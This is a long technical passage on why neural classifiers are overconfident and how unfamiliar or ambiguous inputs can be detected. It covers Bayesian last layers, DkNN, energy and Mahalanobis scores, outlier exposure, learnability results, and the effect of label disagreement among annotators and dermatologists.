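A radial basis function (RBF) network stores a set of examples. Each example adds an amount to the logits proportional to exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input and γ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance. Far from every stored example, all the contributions are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also prove this and give a formula for how far away the input must be.

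Suppose an RBF network stores one example of A at x = 1 and one of B at x = 3, with logits 6·exp(−(x − 1)²) and 6·exp(−(x − 3)²). At x = 1 it returns A with 99.7% confidence. At x = 6 the output is within a tenth of a percentage point of 50–50, and it stays there as x increases.

RBF logits produce this behaviour because they all approach the same value far from the data. Using distance isn't enough on its own. The patient model's original logits, −d²/2, were also built from distances, but the difference between two squared distances grows without limit.

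The RBF network also returns 50–50 at x = 2, halfway between its two examples. Only the logits distinguish this ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Both logits are 2.2 at x = 2 and practically zero at x = 6.

Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) offers one answer, which is to train the classifier together with estimates of how common an input is among familiar and unfamiliar data. Controlling those estimates far from the training data guarantees low confidence there.

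### A Bayesian last layer

In the one-input network, h₂'s weight of −3.5 was arbitrary, but the network's predictions used only that value. A Bayesian network replaces each weight with a distribution of plausible values and averages the predictions over them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to limit confidence far from the data. They mostly used the Laplace approximation, which developers can apply to an already trained network. It puts a bell curve around each trained weight. The curve is wide if changing the weight hardly affects the training loss, so h₂'s weight would get the widest curve the method allows.

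With two classes, suppose the logit gap at some input has mean m and standard deviation s. The averaged confidence is then approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), where

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)s²)

Far along a ray, m grows in proportion to distance. So does s, because distance multiplies any uncertainty about a slope. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence levels off below 100%. Since z has the same sign as m, the network's choice of class doesn't change.

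Confidence that stays below 100% can still be very high. In the one-input network, the gap eventually changes by 0.5 per unit. If the standard deviation of that slope is 2, confidence settles at 60%. At 0.5 it settles at 83%, and at 0.1 it settles at 99.97%. The standard deviation depends partly on the prior variance, a setting that describes how widely the weights could plausibly vary before any data arrives. Raising the prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the value by checking confidence on both familiar images and noise.

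In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, the inputs were noise images multiplied by 100. Average confidence was 98.9% for the ordinary network and 50.6% with the Bayesian last layer, close to the ideal 50%. The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and results with ten classes were uneven. With noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer cut confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% on MNIST. Using a distribution over the weights of every layer, rather than just the last, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

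*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a later paper by the same three researchers, addresses the high limit. It adds a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, while the ordinary variance grows only with the square. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, so z shrinks to zero and the predicted probabilities become uniform, even with many classes. The added uncertainty is negligible near the data.

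*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) finds that restricting the method to the last layer doesn't reduce the quality of the uncertainty estimates. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, argues that this restriction ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. The objection matters for inputs like the dogs in the previous section, because once the features have lost the difference between these dogs and cats, spreading the last layer's weights can't restore it. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) reports that the Laplace approximation can also fit the data badly and be unstable.

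### When unfamiliar inputs make a network more cautious

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't explain confident mistakes on ordinary photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Nor does it explain the fooling images, because their pixel values were valid. The theorem is more relevant to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as elapsed time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies it to networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a future date. The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but in tests on synthetic and real data, predictions had already reached their long-run form a few years beyond the dates supplied to the model.

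For images and text, there is evidence of the opposite tendency. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, including blurred faces, sketches of objects and reviews by new customers. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs usually drifted towards a constant, the best single output if the input were ignored. For a classifier, this constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

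Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the layers inside the network. Training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed terms, which don't depend on the input, determine most of the output. Those terms were close to the best constant answer.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different ways of moving away from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction and increase its size. Kang and colleagues change what the image looks like while keeping its pixel values in range, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. That analysis starts with networks that have no fixed terms, so multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies the output by 100. If an unfamiliar input has a logit gap of 0.1,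 the network's confidence is 52%. Multiplying that input by 100 increases the gap to 10 and the confidence to above 99.99%.

The number of input dimensions also matters. The worked network has one input, so x can move far from the data only by getting larger or smaller. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* finds softmax confidence unreliable in such low-dimensional problems, but argues that complex tasks and deeper networks encourage lower confidence on unfamiliar data.

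Some designs prevent a network's outputs from growing without limit. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, which removes most of the effect of the input's size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer bounds the outputs of an infinitely wide network that predicts a number rather than a class. In their experiments, the predictions of small networks also levelled off with the layer, but continued in straight lines without it. In a classifier, as Rashid and colleagues note, bounded logits prevent confidence from tending to 100%. But the bound may still allow very high confidence, since with two classes a logit gap of only 7 gives 99.9%. Batch normalisation, a similar technique that relies on statistics from the training data, provides no such bound.

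Rocha and colleagues suggest that the growth affects only networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation. They argue that softmax outputs can't diverge. The percentages can't, but the logits behind them can, and this drives confidence to 100% in the theorem. Normalisation also doesn't fully explain low confidence, since Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking signals in networks without it.

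Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift towards caution. When they altered digits to cause errors, the outputs moved away from the constant. When they added random speckles to images of faces, the outputs of a network that estimates age also moved away from the constant. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because the speckles resembled wrinkles.

The constant prediction that a network drifts toward on unfamiliar inputs may not be cautious enough. If 90% of the patients in a training set were healthy, a network that drifted all the way would predict "healthy" with 90% confidence for a very strange record. Kang and colleagues show that developers can get a safer constant by changing the training goal. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same one of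 ten equally common classes scores −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As the images became less familiar, these networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers almost never did.

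## A digit classifier shown letters: can unfamiliar inputs be detected?

A confidence threshold can catch unfamiliar inputs only if a network gives them lower confidence than familiar ones. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether two networks do this. The first read handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.2% accuracy. They showed it NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, in the same size and format as the digits. The second read house numbers from SVHN with 90.6% accuracy, and they showed it the animals and objects of CIFAR-10. They also showed each network its own test images rotated by 45 degrees.

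| Network | Images shown | Average softmax confidence | Average DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

The last column comes from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), the paper's proposed detection method. The softmax confidences are less alarming than the 99.99% for fooling images. With ten classes, confidence can't fall below 10%, so an average of 33% means at most 29% of the letters got a confidence of 90% or more. But Papernot and Frosst point out in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that a large share of the letters still got medium to high confidence, even though the classifier was wrong about every letter.

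### How DkNN works

DkNN leaves the trained network as it is and checks each answer against the training data.

1. Run every training image through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. Run the new image through the network. At each layer, find the k training images whose stored outputs are most similar to the new image's output. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each class, count how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of the class, and a low count means that the training data supports it.
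4. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, which for the digits was 750 labelled images kept out of training. The p-value of a class is the share of calibration images whose own correct label had a nonconformity at least as high.
5. Return the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the answer. DkNN also gives a separate "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

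In a made-up example with three layers and k = 5, each image has 15 neighbours. Of the 20 calibration images, eight have a nonconformity of 0, five have 1, three have 2, two have 3, and the last two have 7 and 9.

| New image | Labels of its neighbours | Nonconformity of "4" | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 4 | Fourteen 4s, one 9 | 1 | 12/20 = 60% | 100% |
| The letter A | Seven 4s, four 9s, two 7s, two 1s | 8 | 1/20 = 5% | 100% |
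| A smudged 4 or 9 | Eight 4s, seven 9s | 7 | 2/20 = 10% | 95% |

The letter gets a confidence of 100% because no other digit fits it as well as 4 does. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high for most inputs, so they relied on credibility instead. But credibility is nearly the same for the letter and the smudged digit. To tell the unfamiliar image from the ambiguous one, a person would have to look at the neighbours, which have four different labels for the letter and two for the smudged digit.

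If new digits come from the same distribution as the calibration images, no more than about 5% of them should have a credibility below 5%, so a cut-off at that value would accept roughly 95% of familiar images. The letters' average credibility of 6% suggests that the cut-off would reject many of them, but we can't calculate an FPR95 from an average.

DkNN can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because it counts the neighbours' labels and ignores how far away they are. Suppose we apply the same idea to the two-field patient model, using ordinary distance. The nearest neighbours of the 40-year-old who weighs 200 kg would be the heaviest patients in the training set, nearly all of whom have diabetes. Since their labels agree, the diagnosis would get high credibility, even though the record is far from all of them. A network with several layers makes such agreement less likely for an unfamiliar input,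 but doesn't rule it out.

DkNN also proved unexpectedly useful for finding labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where DkNN predicted a digit other than the official label with high confidence, and found several that people had labelled wrongly, including a 4 marked as a 9.

### An attacker who knows about the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked their own method. They assumed an attacker who knows how DkNN works and has the training set. The attacker takes an image, finds an image of a different class with a similar first-layer output, and changes the first image's pixels until the two outputs are as similar as possible. Once the neighbours in the first layer have the wrong label, those in later layers tend to have it too.

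The attack changed DkNN's answer on 19.6% of the MNIST images when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.3. On house numbers, it succeeded for 70.0% of the images with changes of at most 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel reply that the altered images often look ambiguous to a person or actually show the new digit. Their grid of examples supports this, but it doesn't show how many of the 70% a person would still have read correctly.

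Sitawarin and Wagner later built a stronger attack by replacing the neighbour search with a smooth approximation. Papernot and Frosst object that the attack's wrong answers had low credibility, so a threshold could still reject them. To get past the threshold, an attacker has to produce a wrong answer that also has high credibility.

### Scores from the end of the network

DkNN has to store and search the outputs of every layer. Most detectors use only the last layer or two and give each input a single familiarity score.

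In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence, the largest of the softmax outputs, as a simple baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still compare new detectors with it.

Averaging several versions of a network doesn't remove the overlap in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro shows examples from a digit network that switches off random units and averages the results of repeated runs. The network gives very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing and high uncertainty to some real digits.

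The energy score is the one that Liu and colleagues built from the overall level of the logits. With K classes, and the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

score(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

This gives 2.41 for the cat, dog and rabbit logits of 2, 1 and 0, and −7.59 for logits of −8, −9 and −10, although the softmax percentages are identical.

The Mahalanobis distance is measured on features, the numbers that the second-to-last layer passes to the last one. If e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix (a table of how widely the features vary and how they vary together), then

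d²(x, c) = (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

and the score is minus the smallest d² over all the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference relative to the usual spread. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input five units from the average on the first feature has a d² of 25, while one five units away on the second has a d² of only 0.25.

This adjustment makes sense for describing the familiar data, but it can hide an unfamiliar input that differs mainly in a feature that varies a lot among familiar inputs. Li and colleagues gradually replaced Σ with a matrix that treats all features alike. Their model became worse at describing the familiar photographs but better at detecting unfamiliar ones at every step.

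### Why a model of P(input) does not solve the problem

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable each image is, and reject improbable images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models, when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the training photographs. Li and colleagues cite two other papers with similar results.

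Even a perfect model of the familiar images can give unfamiliar images a higher density. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in familiar images these numbers are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar images are plainer, with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the correct model of the familiar images, an image's log density is a constant minus half the sum of its squared numbers. That sum is about 3,072 for a familiar image and 768 for an unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image's log density is about 1,152 higher. Practically every unfamiliar image will have a higher density than every familiar one.

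In this example, a blank image of zeros has the highest density, even though the familiar source would practically never produce one. A detector could reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density, and that would work very well here. However, Li and colleagues point out that a typical input can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can lead to very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

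The more basic problem is still that the answer depends on the unfamiliar source too. By Bayes' rule, what matters is the ratio

P(x given unfamiliar source) / P(x given familiar source)

A generative model of the familiar data gives only the denominator of the ratio. Changing the units or coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio avoids the problem that Le Lan and Dinh found with densities alone.

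Li and colleagues use single numbers to illustrate how the source of unfamiliar inputs affects detection. The familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow normal distributions centred at 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each number by its density under the correct familiar model gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model wrongly centred far below zero does better, at 92.1%, because its density falls from left to right across the data and the unfamiliar numbers tend to be further right. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 7.9%.

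More powerful generative models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues tested a family of models trained on photographs of faces and found that those that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A modern diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also failed badly as a detector.

### Training on sample outliers

If detection depends on the unfamiliar source, developers can try to supply examples of it. Outlier exposure adds a collection of sample outliers to the training data and teaches the network to give all K classes equal probability on them. The loss becomes

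average over familiar images of [−log P(correct class)] + α × average over outliers of [−(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K]

where p₁ to p_K are the softmax outputs and α sets how much the outliers matter. With ten classes, an outlier adds 2.3 to the second average if every class gets 10%, which is the minimum. It adds 6.2 if one class gets 99.1% and the others get 0.1% each. The training on noise images in the previous section worked in a similar way, but here the outliers are usually real photographs.

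Equal probabilities may be too strict a target. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a network shown a school bus should still give "truck" a higher probability than "cat". Their version trains the network towards a softened copy of its own prediction, which preserves some of that similarity. They compared the methods on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks that separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD images, which are clearly different. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better).

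| Method | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48% / 32% | 55% / 59% | 55% / 35% |
| Energy score | 61% / 42% | 56% / 57% | 60% / 35% |
| Outlier exposure | 20% / 13% | 31% / 55% | 53% / 35% |
| Softened outlier labels | 17% / 11% | 30% / 46% | 51% / 33% |

For CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure nearly halves the errors on near-OOD images but barely helps on far-OOD images. This is probably because the sample outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, as did some of the near-OOD test images, although from different categories. The far-OOD images include digits, house numbers and textures. For ImageNet-200, the outliers came from 800 other ImageNet classes, and outlier exposure made little difference to either group.

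The energy score does worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 in this table, although it did clearly better in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Rankings of detectors often depend on which networks and images researchers choose.

Outlier exposure can also make a network less accurate on altered images of familiar classes, such as noisy ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy on such images was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. The network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of unusual images, which also made it worse at classifying unusual images of familiar classes. A hospital that wants a model to cope with a new scanner may therefore have to choose between one that recognises the new images as different and one that reads them correctly.

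### How good are current detectors?

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 12 detectors that work on an already trained network. Their own detector uses the Vendi score, which measures the diversity of a set. Two identical images have a Vendi score of 1. Adding a third identical image leaves the score at 1, but adding one that has nothing in common with them raises it to 1.8. The detector calculates how much a new image would raise the score of each class's training features, and gives more weight to classes to which the network assigns higher probabilities.

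Here is the FPR95 of four of the detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to stored features, whereas DkNN counts labels. The first three columns of results are averages over several collections of unfamiliar images, and the last two show the hardest and easiest collections for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ImageNet, hardest | ImageNet, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
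| Softmax confidence | 37% | 57% | 60% | 81% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28% | 56% | 53% | 89% | 41% |
| Mahalanobis (improved version) | 29% | 54% | 45% | 83% | 19% |
| Vendi novelty | 27% | 53% | 39% | 76% | 13% |

On ImageNet, the newest method accepts about a third fewer unfamiliar images than softmax confidence does. On one network it takes 0.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 65 for the improved Mahalanobis method. But on CIFAR-100 it gains only five percentage points over the simplest detector, and on the hardest ImageNet collection it still accepts three quarters of the unfamiliar images. Two other detectors also do better than it on one of the three network designs tested on ImageNet.

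Unfamiliar text can be even harder to detect. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on familiar data. When they gave it sentence pairs from another collection, the uncertainty-based detectors did about as well as flagging inputs at random, missing more than 95% of the new pairs.

### What an FPR95 of 40% means in use

Benchmarks test familiar and unfamiliar images separately, so FPR95 and AUROC don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. But a person who reviews the flagged inputs will notice that more of them are false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and uses a detector with an FPR95 of 40%, about the best ImageNet average in the table.

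| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flagged inputs (11%) are OOD, so the reviewer has to look at about nine inputs to find one. The detector also misses 40 OOD inputs. It still does much better than flagging at random, which would find one OOD input in every hundred flagged, and it reduces the share of OOD inputs among those the classifier answers from 1% to 0.4%.

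Better ranking alone would still leave most alarms false. A detector with an FPR95 of 0% would catch all 100 OOD inputs, but it would also flag 495 familiar ones, because the threshold accepts only 95% of familiar inputs. Only 17% of its alarms would be right. Accepting 99% would cut the false alarms from 495 to 99, but it would also let more OOD inputs through unless the detector separated the two groups very well. We can't work out how many more from FPR95 alone.

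When unfamiliar inputs are more common, a larger share of alarms is correct. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the original detector would flag 600 OOD inputs and 450 familiar ones, so 57% of its alarms would be correct. A clinic can't work out its own percentage without estimating how often it sees patients unlike those in the training data.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that these error rates come from a mistake in the whole approach. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure how unusual its internal numbers are. Neither measures the probability that an input came from another source. In one of their tests, an ImageNet network showed the same range of uncertainty for striped textures as for familiar photographs, and every uncertainty score they tried could tell the two apart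 only about as well as chance.

To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups completely. Its AUROC on a difficult collection was more than five percentage points short of perfect, even with features from the largest network they tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might separate the features better.

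The larger problem was often that detectors had no way to identify which features to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar collection from familiar inputs, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) later found a similar gap in other data. It tested 19 combinations of networks and unfamiliar classes, including documents and text. A linear reader trained with labels marking which inputs were unfamiliar achieved an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched its performance.

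Balachandran also shows that a very low score can come from a faulty benchmark. In one test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, but they were in both the network's training data and the detector's sample of familiar documents. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%.

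This mistake doesn't seem to explain the high error rates on standard benchmarks. Balachandran developed a test for it and applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections. The test flagged only one pair, which is hard to separate even without the mistake. Some older ImageNet benchmarks have a different flaw, because many of their "unfamiliar" photographs contain objects from the familiar classes.

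Li and colleagues extend their criticism to Bayesian methods, such as the Bayesian last layer in the previous section. They argue that more familiar data narrows the range of plausible weights and makes the network more certain, although unfamiliar inputs are no less likely to arrive. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse. But more data doesn't always narrow the plausible range of every weight, as their argument requires. In the previous section's one-input network, a million more examples between 0 and 4 would leave the second hidden unit's weight just as uncertain. The objection is strongest when the familiar data already determines all the weights that the network will use for an unfamiliar input.

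Another response is to use different features, since the classifier's own have lost information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a classifier trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, discards the information that identifies the domain, because every training example shares it. The proposed remedy, domain filtering, uses a separate representation that retains this information, and it can be combined with existing detectors. It should help a chest X-ray model detect a photograph of a house number, but it is less clear that it would help with an X-ray of a disease missing from the training data, since that image comes from the right domain.

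### What can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

New detectors often start with an existing score and adjust it. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that no such adjustment can improve detection for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources. Suppose the old score rates input A as more familiar than input B, and the new score reverses that order. If the familiar source only ever produces A and the unfamiliar source only ever produces B, the AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. An adjustment can avoid every such case only by leaving the order of all inputs unchanged, and then it doesn't improve the AUROC.

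Those two sources are artificial, and an adjustment that fails on them may still help with real photographs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their results from 2022 on the more general question of whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

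They prove that this is impossible if there is no limit on how the sources may overlap. Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that 60% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar numbers lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts everything between 0 and 1 and is never wrong. If the unfamiliar numbers are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best rule rejects everything and is wrong 40% of the time. The training data is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the right rule for each.

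Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even if their source never overlaps with the source of the training examples. A thousand training examples between 0 and 1 might come from a source that can produce any number in that range, or from one that produces only a million particular numbers, with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps between them. The examples aren't enough to tell whether a new number that falls between two of them is familiar or unfamiliar.

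For detectors built from a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possibilities each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. More usefully, they show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

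Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about what reasonable assumptions can achieve. Their basic procedure accepts an input only if no unfamiliar source that fits the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from anything the familiar source can produce, the procedure simply accepts everything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

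If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the procedure still succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every source. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for non-overlapping sources if the density of either one changes smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks often have properties like these.

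The number of examples can still be enormous, because the procedure may need one from every part of the region. If the region is ten times as wide as τ, it contains about 100 squares of width τ in two dimensions, but about 10²⁰ cubes in 20 dimensions. Real images fill much less of their space than in this worst case, which is why detectors that use distances can work.

The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and dogs overlapped with cats in its features, so τ is effectively zero there. More photographs of the same three classes would not create a gap.

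## Images that fit two classes: ambiguity and overconfidence

In a case from *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), six dermatologists examined the same photographs of a growth on a patient's skin. Three ranked hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first. One answered only melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and the other two preferred other diagnoses. Five of the six listed melanoma as a possibility. If developers keep only the most popular diagnosis, hemangioma, as the label, a classifier will learn from this case as if nobody had suspected cancer.

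### Seven labels against three

Papernot says that ordinary training treats every example as unambiguous. Whether that is true depends on where the labels come from and how closely the model can fit them.

The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is called cross-entropy. Suppose ten patients have identical records, and seven have the label "diabetes" and three "healthy". The model has to give all ten the same probability of diabetes, p, so the average loss is

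L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when the model returns 70%, the correct answer.

Now suppose the clinic records weight to the nearest gram, so no two records are the same. A flexible model can then give a high probability of diabetes to the seven records with that label and a low one to the other three. If it gives each record's label probability p, the average loss is −log p.

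| p | Loss, identical records | Loss, unique records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 2.073 | 0.001 |

In the last column the loss keeps falling, so confidence approaches 100% as training continues. Suppose the model then gives each new patient of this kind the label of the most similar old record. It will be almost certain every time, but right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always answering "diabetes" would be right 70% of the time.

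Majority voting causes the same overconfidence even in an inflexible model. If ten doctors judge one record, seven say diabetes, and the developers store only the winning label, the loss is lowest when the model gives diabetes a probability of 100%. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) points out that a majority label is the ideal training target for an image only if every other class has zero probability.

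So training with cross-entropy favours correct probabilities even on ambiguous examples, if the labels reflect the real disagreement and the model can't memorise each label.

### Fifty opinions per photograph

To measure how often people disagree about what an image shows, Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Each of 2,571 online participants sorted 200 photographs into the ten classes, which gave about 51 answers per photograph. The researchers chose these photographs partly because they are only 32 pixels wide, and people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Much of this ambiguity would disappear if the photographs were sharper.

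Stutz and colleagues later used these answers to estimate how likely it was that each photograph's top label was truly the most popular. For 178 of the 10,000 photographs, or 1.8%, they were less than 99% certain. These are the near-ties, so the figure leaves out many other photographs that people disagreed about. If 35 people say "cat" and 15 say "dog", another 50 people would almost certainly favour "cat" too, so the photograph would probably not be among the 178, even though 30% of people chose "dog".

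Peterson and colleagues then trained eight network designs on the full spread of human answers, known as soft labels, and compared them with the same designs trained on single official labels. The networks had only 9,000 photographs to train on at a time, so accuracy was modest. Soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less similar collection, which included zebras labelled as "horses". They improved confidence more than accuracy, making the networks far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

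Another of their experiments separates the effect of using a single label per image from the effect of majority voting. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10, trained them further on different kinds of labels, and measured the cross-entropy between the networks' outputs and people's answers. For the VGG design, the cross-entropy was 0.54 after further training on official labels, 0.34 with soft labels, and 0.35 when each label was a single answer drawn at random from the human ones. Two other designs, DenseNet and PyramidNet, showed the same pattern. A single label per image therefore works nearly as well as a soft label, provided that it is one person's answer and not the winner of a vote.

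### When dermatologists disagree

Ambiguity is much more common in medicine. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports that three dermatologists all agreed on the main diagnosis in 62% of 428 acne cases, but in only two of 49 cases of allergic contact dermatitis, a rash caused by touching an allergen.

Stutz and colleagues studied a related collection covering 419 skin conditions. They treated each dermatologist's ranked list as evidence of how plausible each condition was, and generated 1,000 sets of labels consistent with the lists. In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis varied noticeably between sets. The same classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4% depending on the set. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the disagreement but left many cases uncertain.

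Disagreement can also come from careless labelling, which developers could fix by hiring better labellers. The researchers reviewed some of the most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a little to mistakes. This was a small, informal exercise, but it suggests that showing the same photographs to more doctors would often not settle the diagnosis, though questioning the patient or doing a test might.

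When an image fits two classes, scores against a single label are hard to interpret. If experts split evenly between two diagnoses, each expert will match the stored label about half the time, and so would someone who chose between the two by tossing a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the labels are this uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random labeller.

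*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that people and networks have trouble with the same images. The researchers mixed 190 magnified photographs of skin growths that their networks consistently misclassified with 80 that every network got right. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, diagnosed them all without seeing the labels. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The doctors' agreement with the official labels was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on the ones they misclassified. Their agreement with each other fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28.

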